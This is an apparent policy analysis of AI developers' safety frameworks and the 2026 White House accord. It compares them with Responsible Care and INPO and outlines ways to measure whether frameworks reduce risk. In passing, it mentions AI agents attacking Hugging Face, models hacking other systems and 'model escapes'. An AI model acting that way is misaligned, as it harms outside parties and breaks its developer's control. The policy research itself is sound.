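On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems unintentionally.
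2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports.

On paper, the last two layers ask for more than SB 53 does, but the signatories say only that they "believe each company should" put them in place. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Its writer used to negotiate security agreements for the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, where the law required every agreement to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord fails that test because nobody can prove that a company has stopped believing it should put the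 layers in place. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method.

A more hopeful Cato Institute commentary suggests that the FTC could punish signatories that break their public promises, and that courts might come to treat the four layers as an industry custom that binds companies outside the accord. The second possibility matters because Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the meeting but did not sign. Both possibilities seem doubtful based on the accord's text alone. If an OpenAI agent hacked another company, OpenAI could still truthfully say that it believes companies should have robust controls. The FTC would have a better case if a company had separately claimed that its auditor was in place, or that its agents could not reach outside systems.

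The Cato commentary also raises the concern that the accord leaves the government too much freedom. The accord does not say what makes controls "robust", which agency decides, or what sanctions may follow. An administration could ignore a company's failures or cite a vague breach to punish a company it dislikes. Even a careful company with a good audit has no guarantee that the government will leave it alone.

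It is too early to say whether the accord delayed legislation. Congress was deadlocked before the meeting and had passed no frontier law by mid-November. The accord did not stop California, which issued its subpoena within about a day and sued seven weeks later. Work also continued in Congress, where Senator Cantwell's own framework for frontier AI was under discussion by 9 October. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had said in August that he wanted a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing, and he expected a chance to pass one early in 2027, when the new Congress arrives.

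The accord leaves room for its measures to become law. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can now say that six large developers have accepted outside audits in principle, while opponents can say that Congress should wait to see whether the companies put the four layers in place. Signatories that want the accord to lead to a law could support the bill's audit requirement.

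## What did self-regulation achieve in other industries?

Nobody can know yet whether AI developers' promises will make the companies safer or delay stricter laws. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators made similar promises decades ago, after disasters in their industries, and researchers have had time to study the results. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme do not seem to have cut pollution faster than companies that stayed out. Nuclear operators seem to have done much better, but they had inspectors and a regulator that could shut down their plants.

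### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent ten years earlier. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at a careless company could ruin a careful one's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

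The codes left about as much to each company's discretion as SB 53 does. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

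Supporters thought the programme could work without penalties because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, staff would absorb new values, and companies would teach one another cheaper ways to cut waste. People have much the same hopes for a race to the top among AI developers. Critics expected companies to join for the reputation without doing the work.

King and Lenox could test these predictions because federal law makes American factories above a certain size report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated each plant's emissions from its size and product,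 and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the estimate. This let them compare a large maker of synthetic fibres with other fibre makers rather than with a much cleaner producer of industrial gases.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more for their size and products. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than the others, relative to their industries, by 0.045 standard deviations a year when King and Lenox compared companies and by 0.021 when they compared plants. These differences are small, but they are the opposite of what the programme was meant to produce.

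The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The cuts accelerated after 1990, mostly because of companies outside Responsible Care. Non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards the companies that had not joined. If so, it raised standards mainly among those companies. Other changes in the 1990s, such as new regulations, could also explain the acceleration.

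### Did the programme slow its members down?

Membership may not be the reason members improved more slowly. Companies whose pollution was unusually hard to reduce may have joined because they needed help or protection from criticism. King and Lenox therefore ran another analysis, which tested whether companies' performance changed when they joined or left during the period. The estimated effect of membership was still negative, but it could be due to chance.

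In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their own study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this analysis depended on the few companies that switched. They also distrust a figure that King and Lenox used to estimate changes in plant size. Factories were supposed to divide each year's output by the previous year's, but a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

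The economists looked for factors that made a plant's owner more likely to join but had no direct effect on that plant's pollution. In their example, a company such as Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Because it has to do that work anyway, joining Responsible Care costs the company less. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes part of the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The economists could then compare plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure elsewhere. They used two other factors in the same way, namely whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

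Economists call such a variable an instrument, and the method works only if the instrument affects pollution only through membership. The New Jersey plant would not meet this condition if Dow's engineers learned something there and used it in Louisiana. But that would lower pollution in Louisiana and make Responsible Care look better than it was, so it could not explain a bad result in this example.

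Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, a plant whose owner took part in the self-regulation program released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than a statistically equivalent plant whose owner did not. Pollution from all the plants together was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership set a plant back by nearly four years.

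The size of that increase is less certain than its publication in a journal might suggest. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither version found a reduction, and neither did King and Lenox. A company might pollute more after joining if membership leads neighbours and journalists to stop watching it, which is the reason King and Lenox give for predicting that members would do worse.

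A few leading companies could in theory keep a programme effective, even if others take advantage of it, because the leaders would lose most if it collapsed and a strict law followed. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a group and estimated that the programme had clearly lowered pollution per employee at only about 1 percent of members' plants.

The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. The same two economists studied that question in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and others in the field cite their research as evidence that self-regulation can improve members' performance. A plausible reason for the difference is that routine emissions mostly harm other people, while an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, which gives managers a stronger reason to use what the association teaches them.

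Responsible Care's association later required outside certification, which *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes as mandatory for every member from 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that his research with Lenox helped bring the programme closer to its promise. The pollution results therefore apply to the earlier code, which nobody checked, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes of that kind.

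Economists also disagree substantially about voluntary programmes in general. Some consider them quite effective at reducing pollution, while others consider them useless or harmful (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at one another's reactors. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The utilities were "hostages" because another meltdown at any plant could have ended nuclear power across the country, so each had a stake in how the others ran their plants.

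INPO's inspectors, some of them on loan from other utilities, visit each plant and grade it. An experienced reactor operator can notice bad habits that a written report would leave out, before anyone is hurt. A poor grade also embarrasses the utility's chief executive in front of people whose opinion matters to them. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment, but its chief executives signed the reports on their own companies.

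Utilities also have a financial reason to care about the grade, because the mutual insurer they own considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums. This matters most for a mediocre plant that complies with the law, because a regulator might have no grounds to act against it. The insurer can also raise premiums in small steps, which a regulator can't do with a shutdown order.

INPO relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, for penalties it cannot impose itself. King and Lenox recount that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO hardly ever had to turn to the commission, probably because every utility knew that it could.

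The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with. Reactors might have become safer after the 1979 accident even without INPO, because the accident frightened operators and led the regulator to demand more. Rees shows convincingly how inspection, peer pressure and the regulator worked together, but not how much each reduced risk.

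### Company plans that the law required

SB 53 makes safety frameworks mandatory, so it most closely resembles other laws that require companies to write their own plans. In the 1990s, fourteen American states passed such laws for toxic chemicals. Plants had to review their production processes and to set goals and procedures for reducing risk, but the state did not prescribe the methods or the results. Legislators have used the same approach for food safety and chemical accidents (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*, 2003).

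*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used reports from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those in the fourteen states that required plans with those elsewhere. Plants that had to write plans cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their production to create less waste, rather than only treat the waste afterwards. Supporters of AI frameworks hope that writing one will improve a company's practices in a similar way.

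Self-selection is less of a problem here than in the studies of Responsible Care, because the state decided which plants had to plan. Some remains, since a state that passes such a law may also have stricter inspectors or angrier residents.

Planning may also produce a burst of improvement that fades. A factory that studies its waste for the first time may find a leaking valve or an easily replaced solvent. By the third plan the easy fixes are gone, and managers may reuse the previous plan with a new date. Larger reductions after a law takes effect could reflect either a burst or a lasting change in management, so they don't by themselves show that planning keeps working. The difference matters for AI because models change so quickly that an old plan soon describes the wrong dangers.

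Another difficulty is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, argues that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects a check may pollute less, or may stop understating its figures. AI companies' incident reports have the same ambiguity. If a developer reports ten model escapes one year and thirty the next, it may be losing control of its models or getting better at detecting escapes.

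Responsible Care involved many of the same activities as these laws. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) classify it with a planning duty in the federal Clean Air Act, because both require managers to study accident risks and prepare for them without prescribing a technology. If similar planning reduced pollution where a state required it but not where a trade association did, the legal duty is the obvious explanation. The comparison is rough, though, because the studies covered different plants and used different methods.

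### How voluntary action can forestall a law

The trade association behind Responsible Care was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. One critic who studied its confidential documents concluded that the programme was a publicity effort with the same purpose. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, who cite him, add that policymakers had praised the programme as a model for other industries despite little evidence that it worked.

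Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out a theory of how companies forestall regulation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens can get a law passed only by organising and lobbying, which is expensive. Companies act first, and by voluntarily reducing their pollution a little, they can make the law's remaining benefit too small to justify a campaign.

Suppose a law would reduce the harm from a factory's pollution by $50 million, and nearby residents would have to spend $20 million to get it passed. They would come out $30 million ahead, so they campaign. But if the factory first voluntarily cuts the harm by $30 million, the law would add only $20 million in benefits, no more than the campaign would cost, so the residents don't campaign. They are as well off as they would have been with the law, but the factory has paid for a smaller cut and more pollution remains.

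The same arithmetic shows why voluntary action depends on a credible threat. If an accident has already angered the public and a campaign would cost only $5 million, the factory must offer a cut worth $45 million to prevent it. If a campaign would cost $60 million, nobody will start one, and the factory has no reason to offer anything. Maxwell and his colleagues found a similar pattern in American data. Companies cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members.

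So forestalling a law can benefit everyone under the model's conditions, but those conditions look doubtful for AI. The residents in the example know what the voluntary cut is worth. If they believed it was worth $30 million when it was worth $10 million, they would still stay at home, and would be $20 million worse off than with the law. The example also leaves out people who suffer from the pollution but have no vote in the state, and most victims of an AI catastrophe might be in that position. Finally, it assumes that the factory cannot quietly reverse its cut once the campaign has broken up, whereas a company can revise a safety framework whenever it likes.

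Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to voluntarily cut certain toxic releases, first by a third and then by half. They found evidence that companies joined to head off regulation, discourage boycotts and get more lenient enforcement, but no sign that companies were trying to attract environmentally minded customers. If AI developers are similar, the threat of a law does more than customers' admiration to sustain safety frameworks.

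In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes weaken support for stricter regulation. In experiments, they described such programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials, and measured how much the participants still wanted stricter regulation. Relatively modest programmes reduced the demand in all three groups.

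These experiments measure what people want soon after reading a description. In a real campaign, the activists would also hear from the programme's critics, and another accident might change people's minds. The results make it more plausible that voluntary programmes can forestall laws, but they do not show how often this has happened.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This is awkward for supporters of frameworks, because universal adoption is also the goal of a race to the top. A legislator who sees one careless company outside the programme has a reason to pass a law that binds it, but loses that reason once the company signs, even if the promises are weak. The companies that made the Seoul commitments but were slow to publish a framework may have unintentionally helped the case for legislation.

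Voluntary action could also make a law more popular. Dana and Nadler (2019) contrast this possibility with the forestalling hypothesis in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. For example, SB 53's supporters used company frameworks as an argument for the bill.

Self-regulation may delay a law even when it doesn't prevent one. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model the contest between companies, activists and regulators over time, and conclude that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Delay could do more harm in AI than in other industries. A fibre factory's pollution stays roughly the same over two years, but in that time AI models could become far more dangerous than the ones that prompted the debate.

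### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. In a later summary for the Tuck School, King similarly writes that successful programmes have the backing of a government or pressure group that can discipline members, impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a forum where members can revise the rules.

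| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | None from outside | Industry inspectors visit every plant | Governments test some models by agreement, and Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | The regulator can shut a plant | California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, with no known case so far |
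| Competition | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong |
| Measured results | Yearly toxic releases | Plant records and inspections | No agreed measure of risk |

AI developers have some of the nuclear industry's advantages. Only a dozen or so companies publish frameworks, and they share a reputation, since regulators have questioned several laboratories, not just the one whose agents attacked Hugging Face. In a small group, one or two members may also care enough about that reputation to take on more than their share of the burden, as Anthropic has sometimes seemed willing to do.

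However, peer inspection would be much harder to arrange among AI developers than among nuclear utilities. A utility could let another utility's engineers examine its reactor without losing customers to them, but an AI developer would be showing its most valuable secrets to a direct rival. Independent auditors avoid that problem, but if they check only compliance, they may miss what INPO's inspectors judge, which is whether people are running a plant well. A compliance auditor might have given many members of Responsible Care a clean report.

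Penalties are also less immediate for AI companies than for nuclear plants. No American agency licenses AI models, so an auditor who finds problems has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report them to. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will take much longer than ordering a plant to shut down. The European Commission's powers are closer to those of the nuclear regulator, but it has only begun to use them.

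The best precedent may depend on the danger. An AI agent that escapes and damages its developer's own systems is like an explosion at a chemical plant, because the company suffers too and so has its own reasons to prevent it. A model that helps someone make a weapon is more like pollution, because most of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company. The Responsible Care results suggest that purely voluntary safeguards against misuse deserve less confidence than voluntary efforts to prevent accidents.

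The most serious problem with comparing these industries to AI is measurement. Members and non-members of Responsible Care had reported releases of the same chemicals every year since before the programme began, so economists could discover that it had not reduced pollution. No AI developer reports a comparable measure of catastrophic risk. Counting catastrophes would not help either, since even with thousands of plants to study, King and Lenox considered accidents too rare to reveal much about a company's performance.

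King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, so a failing programme could last longer there than it did among chemical manufacturers. They compare a shared code to a smoke screen because poor performers can look like everybody else as long as outsiders cannot measure what they do. AI companies can hide less in one respect, because each writes its own framework and readers can compare the promises. But Responsible Care's members also had paperwork, and it was a poor guide to their emissions.

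## How could the indirect effects be measured?

Catastrophes are so rare that counting them would not show whether frameworks work. Suppose the chance of one is 1 percent a year and frameworks cut it by a tenth, to 0.9 percent. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would then be 91.4 percent with frameworks and 90.4 percent without them. These chances are so close that an analyst would learn almost nothing from observing such a decade.

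Researchers have to study the steps that would come before a reduction in risk, such as whether a company tests its models sooner or an official acts on a risk report. Those steps leave records, but it is hard to tell from them what a framework caused. Companies chose whether to write a framework, and the ones that cared most about safety would probably have tested more anyway. Frameworks also spread in the same years that models improved, governments set up testing institutes and legislators wrote new laws. The people who know best what a framework changed inside a company mostly work there or helped to write it, so they may not be impartial.

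The most thorough official review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. In February 2026 it called the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain. Most frameworks are recent, companies disclose little about how they follow them, and there are no standardised outside audits. The report also said it was too early to tell in detail how laws such as SB 53 would affect companies' practices or the risk itself.

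Most of the listed research gaps concern whether companies keep their promises, what prevents them from doing so, and how frameworks fit into the rest of their risk management. Indirect effects are harder to establish because a researcher must also show that someone else acted differently as a result.

The pool of experts is small, too. Malcolm Murray, one of the three chapter leads of the International AI Safety Report, also worked on SaferAI's scoring of company frameworks. Rishi Bommasani, a member of the report's writing group, co-wrote both the study of the White House pledges and California's expert report. Counting these works as separate sources overstates how much independent judgement there is, though the overlap doesn't make any of them wrong.

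### What to observe on each route

For each route, a researcher needs something to observe before any catastrophe and a result that would count against the route. The table also has a row for forestalling, which could cancel the benefits of the routes.

| Route | What to observe | Counterfactual | Data | Main confounder | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ability | Testing staff, and lead time between a test result and the release it concerns | The company's plans from before it had a framework | Dated budgets, hiring approvals and test logs | Stronger models, which need more testing anyway | Staff and lead time grow no faster after adoption than before |
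| Informing governments | Agency decisions that cite a company's disclosure | What officials would have learned from their own tests or the press | Decision memos, and a log of what arrived when | Accidents that alarm officials at the same time | Officials had already decided, or never cite the disclosures |
| Industry norms | Changes in other companies' frameworks and conduct after a rival's revision | Their usual rate of change | Archived versions and internal reasons for each change | Summits, laws and advisers that reach every company at once | Rivals change no more than usual, or change only their documents |
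| Template for law | Company text that reappears in dated drafts, and the arguments that won votes | The bill that would have passed without frameworks | Drafts, committee files, lobbying letters and interviews | Expert reports and older standards with the same ideas | The provision was in a draft older than any framework |
| Forestalling | Strict bills that stall after opponents cite voluntary action | Similar bills on subjects with no voluntary programme | Hearing records, veto messages and votes | Lobbying, and fear of driving companies away | Bills advance just as often where companies have frameworks |

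Lead time, the number of days between the end of testing and launch, is usually a better measure of testing than the number of staff. If engineers need thirty days to build a filter, a company that finishes testing forty days before launch can build it in time, but one that finishes ten days before can respond to a bad result only by delaying the launch. Staff numbers are also easy to inflate. A security engineer who has tested models for years may become a "dangerous capability tester" when the company publishes a framework, although her work is the same. Researchers would therefore need job descriptions as well as totals.

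An agency could measure the value of disclosure with a small experiment. It would give sixty officials the same summary of a government test, and give thirty of them, chosen at random, the company's risk report as well. Each official would then estimate the danger and recommend what to do. If the two groups gave similar answers, the risk report would have added little to the government's test. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz used similar experiments to study forestalling in other industries, and an agency could also test whether reading a framework makes officials less interested in a strict law. The experiment would measure what officials learn, but not what they would be allowed to do about it, because participants would not face the pressure that surrounded the export controls on Anthropic's models.

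For industry norms, researchers can look at what happens after one company changes course. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, when eleven other companies had frameworks by METR's count. If each of them revised its framework once a year on average, at random times, about 22 percent would do so in any 90-day period. Two or three revisions within 90 days of Anthropic's would therefore be expected by chance. Six or more would be harder to attribute to chance, because that would happen only about 2 percent of the time.

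That calculation assumes companies act independently, but a new law can make several of them revise their frameworks in the same month, and SB 53 now requires large developers to review theirs every year. Researchers would also have to judge whether each revision copied Anthropic's risk reports, its looser commitments or neither. Whoever makes that judgment should not know which version came first, because they may see imitation if they expect it.

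Software can count the phrases a law shares with earlier documents, but checking only the final text can mislead. In one round of amendments to SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a duty to disclose whether a company could still shut down a model in an emergency. The final law's list of ten subjects doesn't include it. Comparing successive drafts would show that the duty was dropped, and might link the change to a letter from an opponent. Other states' bills would provide more drafts to compare. CSIS mentions proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts that, like California's law, centre on safety frameworks.

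### Tracing one provision of SB 53 to its causes

California passed SB 53 only once, so researchers can't learn why by averaging over many cases. Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. An analyst estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if a rival explanation were true. The analyst then divides the first probability by the second and multiplies the odds on the claim by the result.

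For example, SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a large developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously". The claim to test is that California would not have enacted this requirement if companies had not already been publishing frameworks. The probabilities that follow are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if frameworks were needed | Probability if they were not | Ratio | Odds on the claim |
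|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| The law's text matches company frameworks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| A drafter says the frameworks made the duty possible | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 to 1 |

The analyst starts at even odds. Matching text only doubles the odds, because similar wording could have come from an expert report or an older standard. The drafter's statement multiplies the odds by five, to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 percent.

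This multiplication is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, so that the match doesn't make the drafter's statement any more or less likely. They may well be dependent. Suppose drafters credit company frameworks only after noticing that the texts match. The texts then match whenever a drafter makes the statement, so the match adds no further evidence. The correct odds in that case are 5 to 1, or 83 percent, even though the four probabilities are unchanged. With other kinds of dependence, the same probabilities allow odds as low as 3 to 1.

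The legislature's findings in California's SB 53 and the reporting page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, both call frameworks an industry best practice. The office was probably repeating the act, so an analyst who updated the odds separately for each statement would count one opinion twice.

The drafter's motive also matters. In the table, a drafter would wrongly credit the frameworks only one time in ten, which might be reasonable for a private note written before the vote. But when Senator Wiener publicly announced that SB 53 would codify voluntary agreements, he needed to reassure legislators whatever the bill's real origins. If a senator in his position would have said this with probability 0.4 even if the frameworks were unnecessary, the ratio falls from 5 to 1.25. Combined with the matching text, that gives odds of 2.5 to 1, or 71 percent.

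Other official sources credit the governor's expert group. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as having "built on the recommendations" in the group's report. The Assembly committee also attributed its amendment on capability thresholds to the group. These statements are weak evidence against the claim, because a governor who convened a group of experts will probably credit them whether or not frameworks were needed. If the probability of such praise is 0.7 when frameworks were needed and 0.9 when they were not, the praise lowers the original odds from 10 to 1 to about 7.8 to 1.

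The experts could also have taken the idea of thresholds from company frameworks. The official account would then be accurate but incomplete, because the frameworks would still have had an effect through the experts. The group's working papers would be more useful for checking this than another comparison of the published texts.

Some evidence adds little support to a claim when it is found but would count heavily against the claim if it were missing. Suppose the sponsors of the publication duty would have known about company frameworks beforehand with probability 0.98 if the duty depended on those frameworks, and with probability 0.8 if it did not. Starting from even odds that the duty depended on them, learning that the sponsors knew raises the odds only to about 1.2 to 1. Learning that the sponsors had never heard of the frameworks would lower the odds to 1 to 10. Wiener's announcement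 shows that he did know, so it supports the claim only slightly.

An email in which an undecided legislator wrote that she could support the duty because companies already published such documents would be much stronger evidence. Few such emails exist, even when the explanation is true. But if the probability of finding one were 0.2 when frameworks were needed for the duty to pass and 0.01 when they weren't, finding one would multiply the odds that they were needed by twenty. The email would also be evidence about persuasion, which matching text doesn't measure, because a drafter can copy a provision that would have passed anyway or invent one that passes only because companies are already doing something similar.

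Invented probabilities cannot replace archival evidence, and an analyst can choose numbers that produce the answer they want. It would help to have two analysts, one sympathetic to frameworks and one sceptical, write down their probabilities before they read the files. If they end up at 60 and 95 percent, they should publish both figures and identify the evidence they disagree about.

### What a comparison of twelve companies can show

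Statistics can rule out luck more easily than self-selection, in which companies that were already safer adopt frameworks earlier. Suppose the first three companies to adopt frameworks all scored higher on some measure of safety than the other nine. There are 220 ways to choose three companies from twelve, so if adoption order were unrelated to safety, the early adopters would have the top three scores one time in 220.

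The real pattern is slightly weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came first, second and fifth in the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to twelve frameworks, so their ranks add up to eight. Only four of the 220 possible sets of three have a total of eight or less, so three frameworks picked at random would do as well one time in 55. That is still unusual, but it is weaker evidence if the analyst decided to add up ranks only after seeing the scores.

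Neither figure shows that adopting early made a company safer. A company whose leaders worry about catastrophes may, because of that worry, both write a framework early and hire good testers. Early adopters would then outperform the rest even if their frameworks had no effect. A more precise calculation would not rule this out, because it tests only whether the pattern arose by chance, not whether it arose from self-selection.

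Comparing changes over time removes some of this bias. Suppose the early adopters averaged ten testers each a year before their frameworks and thirty a year after, while the other companies went from four to fourteen. The early adopters gained twenty testers per company and the others ten, so adoption appears to have added ten. This calculation subtracts existing differences between the groups and growth common to both.

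The comparison does not subtract growth that the early adopters would have had anyway. It covers two years, so if they were already adding five more testers a year than their rivals before any framework existed, that earlier trend would explain the whole apparent effect. To check this, researchers would need records from well before September 2023, and some of the companies were young or had barely begun this kind of testing by then.

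Comparing adopters with non-adopters is also harder when one company's framework influences another's behaviour. If slower companies hired testers because Anthropic's policy had embarrassed them, the norms route worked, but their hiring would narrow the gap between the two groups and make the policy look less effective. Something similar may have happened with Responsible Care, when companies outside the programme began to clean up faster than its members. A finding of no difference between adopters and non-adopters could therefore mean either that frameworks failed or that non-adopters copied them.

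Existing scores could give later studies a baseline. Researchers could also apply the indicators that Wang and colleagues used to what the sixteen companies had published before they signed the White House pledges, and to similar companies that never signed. Companies published less about safety then, so an early score of zero could mean that a company hadn't disclosed its safety work, not that it had done none. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, while the people who know what changed are still there to ask.

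New graders could also apply the criteria of Stelling and colleagues to the frameworks of 2026. If they did not know the dates of the frameworks, they could establish whether frameworks became vaguer once SB 53 attached penalties to them. They would need to score the legal and voluntary documents separately, since a company may have moved a firm promise from one to the other. The scores would still describe only the documents, so somebody would have to look inside the companies to learn about their conduct.

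### Adding up gains and losses

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that frameworks have a 0.3 chance of making possible a law that would otherwise have failed, and that such a law has a 0.3 chance of changing what companies do. If it does, it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percent. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.9 percent of the risk. An estimate of the total effect also has to include the laws that frameworks might prevent.

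Suppose also that there is a 0.1 chance that the frameworks prevent a stricter law, which would have cut the risk by 15 percent after allowing for imperfect compliance. The expected loss from this is 1.5 percent. Overall, the frameworks would raise the expected risk by 0.6 percent, even though they are three times as likely to help pass a law as to prevent one.

| Chance of forestalling the stricter law | Expected loss | Overall effect on risk |
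|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | Lower by 0.6% |
| 6% | 0.9% | No change |
| 10% | 1.5% | Higher by 0.6% |
| 20% | 3.0% | Higher by 2.1% |

So frameworks help if the chance that they forestall legislation is below 6 percent and do harm if it is above. That chance is the least certain number in the calculation. The experiments on support for regulation do not measure how often a voluntary programme stops a bill from passing. To tell a 4 percent chance from a 10 percent one, researchers would want something like a hundred comparable legislatures, but only three American states have passed laws like SB 53.

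Studying the other steps can still be useful because the findings can move the break-even point. If audits showed that such laws change companies' conduct with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the expected gain would double to 1.8 percent. Frameworks would then be worth having unless the chance of forestalling exceeded 12 percent. A policymaker may find it easier to judge whether that chance is above or below 12 percent than to estimate it exactly.

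The overall effect also depends on whether frameworks prevent the stricter law or only delay it. If the risk is spread evenly over the next ten years and the law arrives two years late, a fifth of the law's benefit is lost, so the loss is 3 percent instead of 15. A 0.1 chance of that delay is an expected loss of 0.3 percent, and the overall effect becomes a 0.6 percent reduction in risk. But if most of the risk falls within those two years, a delay is almost as bad as losing the law altogether.

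The calculation covers only the legal route and leaves out any benefit from better testing, better-informed officials or imitation by rivals. Each of these would need its own chain of probabilities. An analyst could not simply add the benefits together, because the same law may depend on several routes.

### A study that could start now

Much of the necessary evidence exists now but will be lost as employees leave, companies reorganise their teams, and people's recollections begin to match the official account. A university team that takes no money from AI developers could start by asking a few companies, agencies and legislators to preserve relevant records. It would interview the engineers who built the safeguards as well as the executives who wrote the policies.

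Companies would need to keep:

- yearly numbers and budgets for testing and security staff, going back to at least 2022, with job descriptions
- a log of every dangerous-capability test, including the ones that went smoothly, with dates, results and any decision that followed
- a short note, written when the company makes a major safety decision, on what it would have done without its framework
- every draft of a framework revision, with the reasons for the changes and any rival's document that staff consulted

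Agencies would need to record:

- when each disclosure arrived, who read it, and whether it contained anything new
- what officials intended to do before they read it and what they did afterwards
- whether they first heard of each incident from the developer, the press, another government or their own testers

Legislative staff could save dated drafts and the letters that prompted each change. Companies and agencies might agree to share more if the team kept confidential files sealed for several years. A company's notes on what it would have done without its framework are the easiest records to falsify, since it could credit the framework every time. But the notes would be written before anyone knew how the decision turned out, and the team could compare them with budgets approved earlier.

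A developer that redacts a document SB 53 requires it to publish must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. For documents from January 2026, that duty ends in early 2031. The law does not give researchers access to the unredacted information, so they would have to negotiate for it before then.

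The first official data are due within weeks, in California's first annual report on critical safety incidents. California Agency Reports lists the due date as 1 January 2027. The Illinois dates come from the text of the act published by the Illinois General Assembly.

| Date | What becomes available | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | California's first annual incident report | Anonymised totals and a narrow definition of an incident |
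| From 1 January 2027 | Illinois summaries of risk assessments for new models, in machine-readable form | Companies write them |
| During 2028 | First Illinois audits, public within 30 days after the company receives the report | Redacted, and limited to compliance |
| By 1 January 2029 | Illinois's first annual incident report | Anonymised totals |

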